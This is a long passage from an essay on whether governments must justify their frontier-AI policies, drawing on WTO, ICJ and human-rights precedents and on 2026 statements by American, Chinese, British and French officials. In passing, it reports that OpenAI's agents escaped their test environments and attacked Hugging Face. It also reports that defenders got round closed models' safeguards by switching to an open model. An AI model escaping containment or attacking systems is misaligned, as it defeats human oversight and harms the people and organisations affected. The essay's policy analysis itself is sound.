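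In the leading case, the United States and Canada challenged the European Community's ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a risk assessment need not put a number on the risk or follow the majority of scientists. Governments may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". But it also ruled that theoretical uncertainty is not enough, because science can never prove that a substance will always be safe.

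Europe lost anyway. Some of the studies it cited had found the hormones safe when farmers used them properly, and others dealt with the hormones in general rather than with residues in meat. One scientist, George Lucier, estimated that eating meat from treated animals would cause about one case of breast cancer among a million women. The Appellate Body gave his estimate little weight because it was not based on research into the meat itself. A minority opinion can justify a restriction, but only if it rests on evidence about the specific danger.

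Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, cite the beef ruling to argue that precaution could help states defend restrictions on AI. They are right that the scientists who fear AI are qualified and respected enough. The requirement for specific evidence would be harder to meet for a ban on superintelligence, because researchers can test only systems that exist. A state would probably do better to restrict a kind of system that researchers had already seen misbehave.

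The food agreement does not apply to AI models. A separate WTO agreement on technical rules for goods also obliges a government to justify its rules on request, and could apply to a rule about AI chips. But WTO members may make exceptions for their essential security interests, and the American government maintains that each country judges these for itself. A state that restricts AI can therefore cite national security to avoid giving reasons, just as a state that permits it can under Article 14.

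Europe kept its ban after losing the case. It commissioned 17 studies to look for better reasons and adopted a revised ban in 2003, while the United States imposed retaliatory tariffs on European goods. In 2009 the two sides agreed that Europe would import more American beef from untreated cattle.

### States that decline to join in

A state can also oppose common action without running a dangerous activity or restricting anything. The World Health Organization (WHO) is one of two international organisations that make their members explain this kind of refusal. Under its constitution, a member has 18 months to act on a convention adopted by the WHO's assembly. If the member has not accepted the convention by then, it must send the director-general a statement of its reasons. The assembly has adopted only two agreements under its treaty-making power, on tobacco in 2003 and on pandemics in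 2025, so there is little evidence on whether writing such a statement ever changes a government's mind. A government can also escape the duty by leaving the WHO, as President Trump ordered the United States to do in January 2025.

The International Labour Organization has used a similar rule much more. Its members must put each new convention before their parliaments or whichever body can act on it. Whenever the organisation asks, a member that has not ratified must report how far its law and practice match the convention and what is preventing or delaying ratification. Independent experts use the reports to survey the subject across all member states, including those that have not ratified.

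The results are mixed. Every member has now ratified the 1999 convention on the worst forms of child labour, the last of them in 2020. The organisation had asked members for annual reports on the most basic conventions they had not ratified, but it had also campaigned for ratification and given governments practical help, so it is hard to say how much the reports contributed. The United States Senate, by contrast, has had a convention on the freedom to form trade unions before it since 1949 and has not approved it. A government can satisfy this rule by writing the same report for decades without changing anything else.

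The newest of these procedures concerns the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In April 2022 the General Assembly adopted resolution 76/262 without a vote. The resolution requires the Assembly's president to call a debate within ten working days of a veto, unless the Assembly is already meeting in an emergency session on the same situation. The state that cast the veto goes to the front of the list of speakers but does not have to speak.

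China and Russia spoke at the first such debate, in June 2022, after vetoing new sanctions on North Korea. Russia and the United States have used the veto repeatedly since, so the prospect of a debate has not stopped them. But the debates put their reasons on the record for countries without a seat on the Council.

None of this would have made the American government explain itself after the Council's meeting on AI in September 2026. The resolution applies only when a permanent member has vetoed a draft, and a permanent member can usually prevent a vote by letting others know the draft would fail. The health and labour rules work because states accepted them when they joined, before they knew which conventions they would dislike. States that want global standards for AI could copy this by first creating a body that is open to all states and asks members only for reasons. States that permit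 frontier AI development might join, since membership would not commit them to any restriction.

### The French nuclear tests

The closest precedent for a state that disputes a risk to other countries is a pair of cases that Australia and New Zealand brought against France at the International Court of Justice in May 1973. France had been testing nuclear weapons in the air above French Polynesia since 1966, and the wind carried some of the fallout to both countries.

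France denied that it was endangering anyone. In letters to the Australian government it argued that nobody had identified any damage from the tests and that Australia could not name a rule setting a limit on fallout. It also pointed out that Australia's own radiation advisers had repeatedly found no hazard to health. These were reasons the Australians could examine. But France also maintained that the court had no jurisdiction, and refused to appear.

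In June 1973, the International Court of Justice voted eight to six to order France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australian territory until the court had decided the case. The judges issued this temporary order because the evidence did not exclude the possibility of irreparable damage, without finding that the fallout was dangerous. People who fear AI would probably meet that low threshold. But Australia could measure the fallout on its own soil, and the dispute was about whether so little radiation would hurt anyone. A state that permits frontier AI development can deny that anything dangerous has reached Australia at all.

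France ignored the order and tested again that summer. In 1974, after further protests, its leaders announced that they would test only underground after that year's series. The judges treated these announcements as legally binding and concluded, by nine votes to six, that there was nothing left to decide. They never ruled on whether a state may expose other countries to a risk that it thinks is negligible. The lawsuits may have helped move the tests underground, but so may the protests and the progress of the French weapons programme, since underground testing was by then practical.

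New Zealand tried to reopen its case in 1995, when France announced another series of underground tests. The judges refused by twelve votes to three, because the original case had concerned tests in the air. One of the dissenters, Christopher Weeramantry, thought France should have had to show that the tests were safe because, as Druzin and colleagues summarise his reasoning, the party that creates a danger may hold most of the information about it. The argument fits frontier AI even better, since the most important evidence is on the laboratories' own computers.

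In 2010 France passed a law to compensate people whom its nuclear tests had made ill, mainly in Polynesia and Algeria. That is a good reason not to leave the assessment of a risk entirely to the government that wants to take it, although it does not show that the Australians were right about the much smaller doses they received.

### Who has to prove the danger

Weeramantry's view has not prevailed. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, which the ICJ decided in 2010, Argentina complained about a large mill that Uruguay had allowed on the river between them, and argued that precaution required Uruguay to prove the mill was harmless. The court accepted that a precautionary approach might help it interpret the treaty governing the river, but held that this did not reverse the burden of proof. Argentina had to prove its claims, though the court expected Uruguay to help by providing evidence.

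Argentina could not prove that the mill had polluted the river unlawfully. But the judges found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform the two countries' joint river commission, and through it Argentina, before approving the project. The mill stayed open because the judges thought that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy. Later that year the two governments agreed that a joint committee of scientists would monitor the mill and the river, which gave Argentina a continuing supply of information about the mill.

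A country that sued the United States over AI would have to prove its case, and there is no proof that a catastrophe is likely. The country would have a better chance of showing that the American government had failed to assess the danger or to consult anyone, because other people can check what a government did. It would also need a court with jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

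The standard for a government's conduct is due diligence, roughly the care one can expect of a good government in the circumstances. The International Law Commission thinks that the required care increases with the danger, that governments have to keep up with new technology, and that one can expect more of rich countries. A government can't excuse itself by saying that its laws give it no power to act. Britain tried a similar excuse in 1872, when arbitrators considered its failure to stop the *Alabama*, a warship that a British yard had built for the Confederacy in the American Civil War. The arbitrators objected that a state must change its laws if they are inadequate.

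The ICJ applied due diligence to climate change in an advisory opinion of July 2025. The judges unanimously held that states must use all the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate, and described the standard of care as stringent. A state may breach this duty by failing to limit private companies' emissions. Producing fossil fuels, licensing exploration for them and subsidising them can also count against it. The judges treated permits and subsidies as the state's own conduct, which weakens the defence that a government merely permits what companies do.

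International lawyers have begun to treat the opinion and the 2001 articles as parts of one body of law. The Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society, cited both in a resolution on the environment beyond national borders.

But the opinion helps the nurse less than it might seem to, because it is not binding and concerns a danger on which governments accept the science. The judges relied on reports by the UN's climate panel, whose summaries member governments approve line by line. The UN's scientific panel on AI has reached no comparable agreement that AI could cause a catastrophe. A state that permits frontier AI development could accept the whole opinion and still reply that a duty to prevent foreseeable harm does not apply to harm that half the experts do not foresee.

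### Whether states must already regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues think this reply fails. They argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Precaution, they say, began in environmental law, spread to public health and consumer safety, and is now a general principle of international law. In their view, it applies even when scientists dispute whether a danger exists, and it obliges states to act rather than just excusing them if they do. Their best authority for this is a 2011 opinion by judges of the UN's maritime tribunal, who held that due diligence can require precaution wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

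Druzin and colleagues then connect precaution to the right to life, because human rights bodies can hear complaints from individuals. States have to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life as well as refrain from killing them. This duty covers threats from private companies and natural disasters, and some human rights bodies think it can extend to people in other countries. For dangerous activities such as running a waste dump, the European Court of Human Rights has required governments to regulate licensing, operation and supervision. Druzin and colleagues conclude that governments have to do the same for AI.

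They acknowledge several objections. A WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. Some scholars think it applies only to the environment, and others think it permits restrictions but does not require them. The European Court has also used a stricter test in cases about the police, which requires that the government knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people.

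Some of the human rights cases they rely on also give them less support than they suggest. They cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders about rising seas, to show that a threat to life can count even if it is 10 to 15 years away. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Committee considered such a threat but found no violation of the right to life, partly because that period left Australia time to protect the islands. It did find violations of the islanders' rights to their culture and to their homes and private lives. A state that permits frontier AI development could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people.

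The European Court's waste-dump case concerned a methane explosion near Istanbul that killed 39 people in 1993. Experts had warned the authorities about the methane two years earlier, and nobody seriously disputed that it could explode. The case shows that a government must act on a specific warning about a known kind of danger. AI is a much harder case because experts disagree about whether the danger exists.

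Druzin and colleagues also argue that no benefit could justify AI development if humanity lost control and died out as a result. No benefit would justify that outcome, but governments have to decide while extinction is only a possibility, and forbidding every chance of it would raise the paralysis objection again. The right to life also supports AI development. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has encouraged states to use AI to protect that right, for example against disease. A patient who might die waiting for a treatment could therefore make the same kind of argument against a state that restricts AI.

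Complaints against the United States face a further problem. Successive American governments have maintained that the main UN treaty on civil rights protects only people on American territory, which would exclude the cousin. The United States has also not joined the system that lets individuals complain under that treaty, and it has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights.

The case for an existing duty to regulate AI is therefore weak at present, but there is much better support for a narrower duty to assess dangers and inform the public about them. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), which Druzin and colleagues also cite, a family living near a gold mine that used cyanide could not prove that the mine had made their son's asthma worse. The European Court still found that Romania had violated their right to private and family life, because it had not properly assessed the dangers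 or informed the public about them. A state can thus owe people an assessment, and an explanation of it, even if they can't show that the danger has hurt them. The case did involve a real accident, a cyanide spill in 2000, and the ruling binds only European states. But it is closer to what the nurse is asking for than a ruling that her government must license AI would be.

### Answering for both mistakes

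Almost all of these procedures take place before anyone knows who was right, and hardly any include a later review of whether the reasons were good. The political philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane designed a procedure for war that would include one. They described it in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), a year after the United States and its allies had invaded Iraq because of weapons that turned out not to exist. They thought that attacking a country before it posed an imminent threat could be justified, but only under rules that made everyone involved accountable.

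A state that wanted to attack would first have to sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body review the matter afterwards. The reviewers would check whether the state's statements had been accurate and its actions proportionate. They would also check the statements of states that had opposed an attack. Either side could face sanctions, depending on the findings. If the Council blocked the attack, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with its own accountability rules.

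The proposal has had critics. Steven Lee disputes the argument for preventive force in *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), and Banta (2018) criticises a group of such proposals while counting them as the most sophisticated of their kind. Much of the moral worry about preventive war does not apply to AI licensing laws, because they do not kill people. The more useful idea is that a state that denies the need to act should have to answer for that later, just like a state that raised the alarm.

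Buchanan and Keohane's reviewers could rely on inspectors to look for the weapons after a war, but reviewers of AI decisions could not always check whether a feared catastrophe would have happened. If a group of states restricts frontier AI and no catastrophe happens, nobody will know whether the restriction prevented one or was never necessary. If they don't restrict it and everybody dies, nobody will be left to conduct a review. Sanctions based on the final outcome could therefore fall only on states that had warned of extinction, which would give governments a reason to keep quiet about the danger.

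The reviewers could instead look at predictions that can be checked sooner, and at whether each government had dealt honestly with the evidence it had at the time. A restricting state might have to say how long its rules would delay new medicines, and a permitting state how well it expected laboratories to contain their systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament suggests that good short-term predictions would not show who is right about extinction, but reviewing them would still discourage careless reassurance. If a government had told the Security Council in June 2026 that laboratories could keep their agents inside test environments, it would have had to account for that statement after OpenAI's agents broke out in July.

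## Whether the reasons given so far are adequate

People who fear catastrophe need a way to judge whether their government has explained its policy on frontier AI, even if they think the policy is a mistake. The test can't be whether the explanation persuades them, because reasonable people may still disagree after a good one. Nor can it be whether the government is right, since nobody knows that yet.

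### Five requirements

Public reason supports a short test. An explanation is adequate if:

1. it addresses the claim people have actually made;
2. it rests on evidence that others can examine;
3. the officials who give it would accept it if the roles were reversed;
4. it is consistent with what the state does elsewhere;
5. it states what would change the government's mind.

Reasons must be relevant because a sufficient reason must still hold given everything else the nurse knows and values. She believes that AI may kill her. If officials never mention this, her belief still defeats everything else they tell her. Similarly, if a man asks whether a bridge is safe, the council does not answer him by saying how much time it will save.

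The dispute is mainly about facts, so the evidence has to be open to examination. A fact that only officials can check gives the nurse little reason to accept anything. A government may have to keep some test results secret, but it can let independent experts see them and publish their conclusions.

Role reversal comes from Rawls, who required officials to believe sincerely that other citizens may reasonably accept their reasons. Nobody can observe sincerity directly, but we can ask whether officials would accept their own reasons if they were in the citizens' position. For example, if a landlord tells his tenants that the boiler has never exploded, we can ask whether that answer would satisfy him if his own children slept above it.

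Consistency is another check on sincerity. A government can treat cases differently, since it may think a technology is safe in its own hands and dangerous in a rival's, but it has to explain the difference.

The requirement that a government say what would change its mind is the hardest to derive, because a policy can be justified now even if nobody has said what should happen later. It belongs in the test because any justification that depends on disputed evidence is provisional. If officials can't name any finding that would alter their policy, the evidence they cite is probably not why they adopted it.

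A government can be right or wrong about AI whether or not it passes this test. It would also be unfair to apply the test to each speech separately, since a minister with a few minutes at the United Nations can't meet every requirement.

### What the asymmetry thesis would leave

A defender of the asymmetry thesis would apply all five requirements to a state that restricts AI development but drop most of them for a state that permits it. If leaving people free needs no justification, officials don't have to address the nurse's claim. On this view, they have done nothing to her, so there are no roles to reverse. They also don't have to say what would change their minds, because people's freedom to act doesn't depend on the evidence. The defender might keep part of the requirement about evidence, since Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to be able to explain the forecasts they act on.

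He would have to apply the presumption of liberty consistently, which may lead further than he would like. The presumption protects chip exporters and foreign programmers as well as OpenAI, so a government that relies on it to leave the laboratories alone has to justify its own export controls. If the government does so by saying that powerful AI is dangerous in the wrong hands, it has told the nurse something about how powerful it thinks AI is.

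### What American officials have said

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, came close to denying the risk in September 2025. He told the Security Council that fixations on social equity, climate catastrophism and "so-called existential risk" were dangers to progress (transcript in United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). He offered no argument that the risk was unreal, so his statement fails as an answer to the nurse on both relevance and evidence. But near-denial does not seem to be the administration's settled view. Vice President JD Vance had already granted that not all concerns about safety "go out the window" (Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025), and by September 2026 Kratsios was saying only that worries about control were no reason to pause.

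Most of the American case consists of other reasons, the oldest of which is growth. Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He predicted revolutionary uses in health care, national security and job creation, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, according to Roll Call's transcript (2025). In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

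This is a reason of the second kind, which leaves open whether the risk exists but denies that it warrants restriction. The nurse can share it, since she may want the cures as much as anyone. But neither man said how large a chance of catastrophe the growth would be worth, so she can't tell whether they have weighed the danger or ignored it. As evidence, Vance said he expected more than half of the world's roughly $700 billion of AI spending in 2028 to take place in the United States, but this shows only that investors expect to make money. His argument that restrictions would unfairly help established companies is better, because economists can check it against what compliance costs firms of different sizes. But it mainly supports exempting small companies, which don't train the largest models.

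The United States has also promised to share the benefits of AI. Kratsios told the Security Council in 2026 that Americans wanted their "allies and partners" to share in them (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, had presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Washington summit and urged governments not to approach AI mainly through "the lens of restriction" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Of all the American reasons, this one best addresses the nurse's cousin in Adelaide, who needs to know why the arrangement works to her advantage, but it offers nothing to the teacher in Chengdu. It is also inconsistent with the export-control directive on Anthropic's models, which had shut out citizens of allied countries too, two weeks before Helberg spoke.

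Officials have pressed rivalry with China more forcefully than any other reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's biggest risk on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he added that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Trump has said that slowing down would help China catch up.

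This reason bears on the nurse's claim because it implies that restriction would exchange one danger for another. But she thinks it would hardly matter who had won if everybody were dead. Bessent would have to compare the two dangers, not just call one of them the biggest. Chinese officials could also use his argument and say that nothing else would matter if America won, and Bessent could not call that unreasonable without giving up his own position. On the other hand, rivalry is the easiest of the American reasons to combine with a statement of what would change the government's mind. An official who believed in it could name the Chinese commitments, and the means of checking them, that would make a slowdown acceptable.

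Trump has also relied on existing American law. He told the General Assembly that the Department of Justice (DOJ) would watch AI closely. Two days later, before meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Calling the DOJ a guardrail comes close to granting that there is a danger to guard against. The nurse learns of no other precaution from the American reasons.

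The Justice Department is the wrong sort of precaution against catastrophe. It can prosecute people or sue companies that have broken the law, which deters fraud and theft. But it can't prosecute anyone after extinction, and Congress has not passed a licensing law that would let it step in beforehand. Computer-crime law generally punishes people who break into systems intentionally, so it is unclear whom prosecutors could charge if an AI agent broke in without instructions. The department is also tasked with suing states over their AI laws, some of which are guardrails. American officials would hardly be reassured if Xi Jinping cited the Ministry of Public Security as China's guardrail.

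The remaining reason is distrust of global control. In 2025 Kratsios argued that broad overregulation leads to centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". The Center on International Cooperation reports that in 2026 he warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and opposed global rules again at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

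Two arguments are mixed together here. The first denies outsiders a say, which has no bearing on the nurse, who is not an outsider and has not asked for a world government. The second is that a body powerful enough to control AI everywhere might become a tyranny. Bostrom has a similar fear, and it is a reason almost anybody could share. But it counts much less against an American licensing law or an agreement to exchange test results than against a strong global regulator. Vance's version is also hard to defend when the roles are reversed. He said in Paris that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening the screws on its technology companies, yet American export rules can punish a company in Singapore for reselling a chip.

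| American reason | Kind of rejection | What the nurse still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Restriction is unwarranted | How large a risk the growth is worth |
| Shared benefits | Restriction is unwarranted | Who will receive them, given the limits on foreign access |
| Rivalry with China | Restriction is unwarranted | What Chinese commitments would be enough |
| Existing law | Restriction is unwarranted | Which law would prevent a disaster |
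| Distrust of global control | Outsiders have no say, and restriction is dangerous | Why this counts against national rules |

The American government may still have a good case, and it could state that case briefly. Officials could tell the nurse that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, and that they let the laboratories continue because they expect great medical gains and because China might catch up within months of a pause. They could publish the results of the government's tests of the strongest models, except for details that would help criminals. They could also promise to halt the largest training runs if China accepted inspections, or if an AI system copied itself out of a laboratory and its developer could not shut it down within a day. They would then have to explain why the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was not serious enough to justify a halt. Even if the nurse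 were unconvinced, she would know which reasons she disagreed with.

### An alert line to Beijing

American officials have meanwhile acted in ways their speeches would not suggest. In May 2026, during a summit in Beijing, they discussed AI guardrails with their Chinese counterparts. They also planned a protocol to keep the most powerful models out of the hands of "non-state bad actors", according to Lawder (2026) in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He said that, as with "any cross-border activity", it was very important for the two leading AI powers to become more transparent with each other (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with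 China*). Bessent kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

Trump made his speech against a globalist scheme two days later. His summit with Xi that week ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). But the White House then announced that the two leaders had agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). It also announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

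In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue aimed to guard against shared risks, exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and keep "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

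Bessent's remarks are a better answer to the nurse than anything Trump or Kratsios told the United Nations. He granted that there are risks and named testing as a precaution that comes before the harm. His remarks are hard to reconcile with leaving AI exactly where it is, or with calling existential risk "so-called". But a government can want an alert line without believing the catastrophe claim, since an incident that affects national security could be an ordinary hack carried out with an AI tool. A week after the speech, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

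The talks also weaken two of the American reasons. The United States has now made an agreement about AI with its main rival without creating a global government, so officials can't treat every international commitment as a step towards one. And if China is willing to discuss testing and incidents, Americans who say that it would never slow down need to explain how they know. The administration still distrusts China, however. In November it imposed new curbs on AI chips, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted among the threats to the détente.

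Bessent's reason for the alert line also applies to countries other than China. If transparency is needed because AI crosses borders, Australians have as strong a claim to it as the Chinese. OpenAI's agent had already crossed Australia's border, and the Australian government had to wait for the company to tell it. The most likely reason for treating the two countries differently is that China is powerful enough to be dangerous if it misunderstands something. That is a good reason to talk to China first, but the cousin in Adelaide can reasonably ask why her government should have to wait.

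### China's case for openness

China also lets its companies develop frontier models, and its rules for them deal mainly with content and data. Its diplomats talk about the danger more directly than the Americans do. Ma Zhaoxu, its executive vice foreign minister, told the Security Council in 2025 that AI must remain under human control, and Xi said much the same standing beside Trump in September 2026. At the Council that week, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation and emergency response to address risks from both the technology itself and its use, according to Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026).

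In the same speech Fu encouraged open-source AI. He said every country has a right to choose its own AI technology and objected to exclusive blocs that force others to take sides. These are reasons against American chip controls, and many governments share them. But they don't address the fear of catastrophe, and open-source release arguably increases the danger. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behavior, nobody can recall every copy. A government that wants AI always under human control and also wants companies to publish their models should explain how it would achieve both.

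Clément Delangue gave the Council part of an explanation. He said that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, his staff tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Other people can examine this evidence, which shows that open models can help defenders, but not that anyone could control a much more capable model after its release.

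China also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. It is not opposed to international oversight within that framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The practical difference from the American position may be small for some time, even though the two sound like opposites, because Ma wanted rules based on broad consensus, and development continues by default until there is one. China has also launched an AI cooperation organisation with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

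Consistency is a problem for China too. In November Fu warned governments against overstretching the concept of national security and putting up technological barriers (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)). But China has itself cited national security when restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers around the world need. It would have to explain why its own barriers are different.

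### Britain and France

Governments that want restrictions have to pass the same test by answering those who object that rules would delay cures, slow growth or keep poor countries dependent on rich ones. At the Council, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that measures in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Britain and France owe him an answer as much as the United States owes one to the nurse.

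On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain to pursue during its presidency of the G20. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

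The proposed agreement has a heading for beneficial use, which begins to address Pakistan's worry but leaves open who would get what. The foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that nobody could ignore the AI executives' warnings "because they are right". People who doubt the executives can't examine that assertion. Britain could offer them better evidence, since its AI Security Institute tests frontier models and publishes some of the results. The claim of a tipping point is also a forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor would want to know what method produced it.

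Burnham's proposal does well on role reversal, because Google DeepMind is based in London and Britain would have to accept the disclosures and checks it wants from others. Its weakness is consistency. A parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). And in February 2025 an earlier Labour government joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration, partly because it thought the text contained too little on governance and security. Burnham could reply that rules in one country achieve little if development continues elsewhere, which may be true, but the Americans make the same argument about China.

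The Compact needs less justification than a ban would, because most of its requests are for information. Its provision on incidents closely resembles what Bessent proposed to He Lifeng. An American official who objects to that provision as global governance would have to explain why it is wrong to send an alert to twenty governments if it is sensible to send one to Beijing.

France made a narrower argument. It told the Council that AI gives more people access to expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that the Council is therefore responsible for the subject. The evidence for this argument is good. Testers can measure how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task, and in 2004 the Council required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. France had also supported a joint statement in December 2025 that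 acknowledged AI's potential for peace as well as its risks, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. But the argument covers only part of the catastrophe claim. A terrorist with a virus could cause mass death, but so could an AI system that escaped human control, and France's point about expertise does not show that such an escape is likely.

The French foreign minister's wish to regulate AI as the world regulated the atom is harder to defend from the position of a country without nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons and asked everyone else to forgo them. France was one of the five but did not join until 1992, and Pakistan never joined. French officials would have to say whether they would accept a similar bargain over AI if France had to go without. France's record on AI rules is also open to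 criticism. In 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the large models that other AI products are built on and preferred codes of conduct. The French company Mistral builds such models.

France has also been accused of exposing other people to a disputed risk. In its letters to Australia about its nuclear tests, it gave more relevant reasons and better evidence than the American government has in most of what it has said about AI.

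In these statements, neither Britain nor France says what evidence would persuade it to relax the rules it wants. This omission matters as much for them as for a permitting state. A government could reduce Bostrom's fear of a permanent ban by announcing in advance which safety results would be enough to lift it.

### Articulate governments

One could object that the test rewards governments that express themselves well. A foreign ministry with good lawyers can write a document that meets all five requirements without changing its policy, but a small state with three officials working on technology can't produce such a document. A reckless government might then do better on the test than a careful one that doesn't know how to write in the approved style.

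This is partly right. Relevance depends mostly on what officials write, and they can write it insincerely. They can also say that they would change course only after an event that is too extreme ever to happen, or one that nobody would survive. Some member governments of the International Labour Organization have filed the same explanation for decades.

Good writing doesn't help much with consistency, which depends on what a government does. Burnham may be more eloquent than Trump, but he still has no AI bill. Evidence is also hard to fake for long if independent experts can examine it. The test should be less strict for small states that decide less about frontier AI. The United States has several frontier laboratories and experts who could write the document in a week, whereas Barbados has no such laboratories, so nobody needs its government to publish test results.

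A more pessimistic form of the objection is that explanations change nothing. The American government could give the nurse a perfect answer and still let every laboratory carry on. That is true, since the duty to explain entitles her only to an explanation. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within ten years may reasonably care far more about stopping it than about hearing why nobody has, and would find even an adequate explanation a poor consolation. A government that offered explanations instead of precautions would deserve the complaint.

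### When nobody is persuaded

Still, an explanation can be useful even if it changes no one's opinion, because it shows people what they disagree about. At present the nurse can't tell whether her government thinks that the risk is tiny, that it is large but worth taking, or that nothing can be done while China continues. Each view calls for a different reply. If the government's estimate of the risk is too low, she needs better evidence. If it is relying on rivalry, she should campaign for an agreement with inspections, since more experiments on AI systems wouldn't address that reason.

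People who do not share the nurse's fears can also use the explanation, but they could do nothing with a refusal to discuss the subject. A senator who has no opinion about extinction may notice that the government is relying on a department that can act only after the harm has occurred. An Australian official may read Bessent's remark about cross-border activity and ask for an alert line too.

People who give reasons can also be held to them. Trump has said that the Justice Department is the guardrail, so after the next incident a reporter can ask what the department did about the last one. The government would commit itself more firmly by saying what would change its mind. Suppose officials had promised to halt the largest training runs if an AI system escaped and its developer couldn't shut it down within a day. If that then happened, the nurse would no longer have to convince them that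 AI is dangerous. She could hold them to a standard they had chosen when they thought they would never have to meet it.
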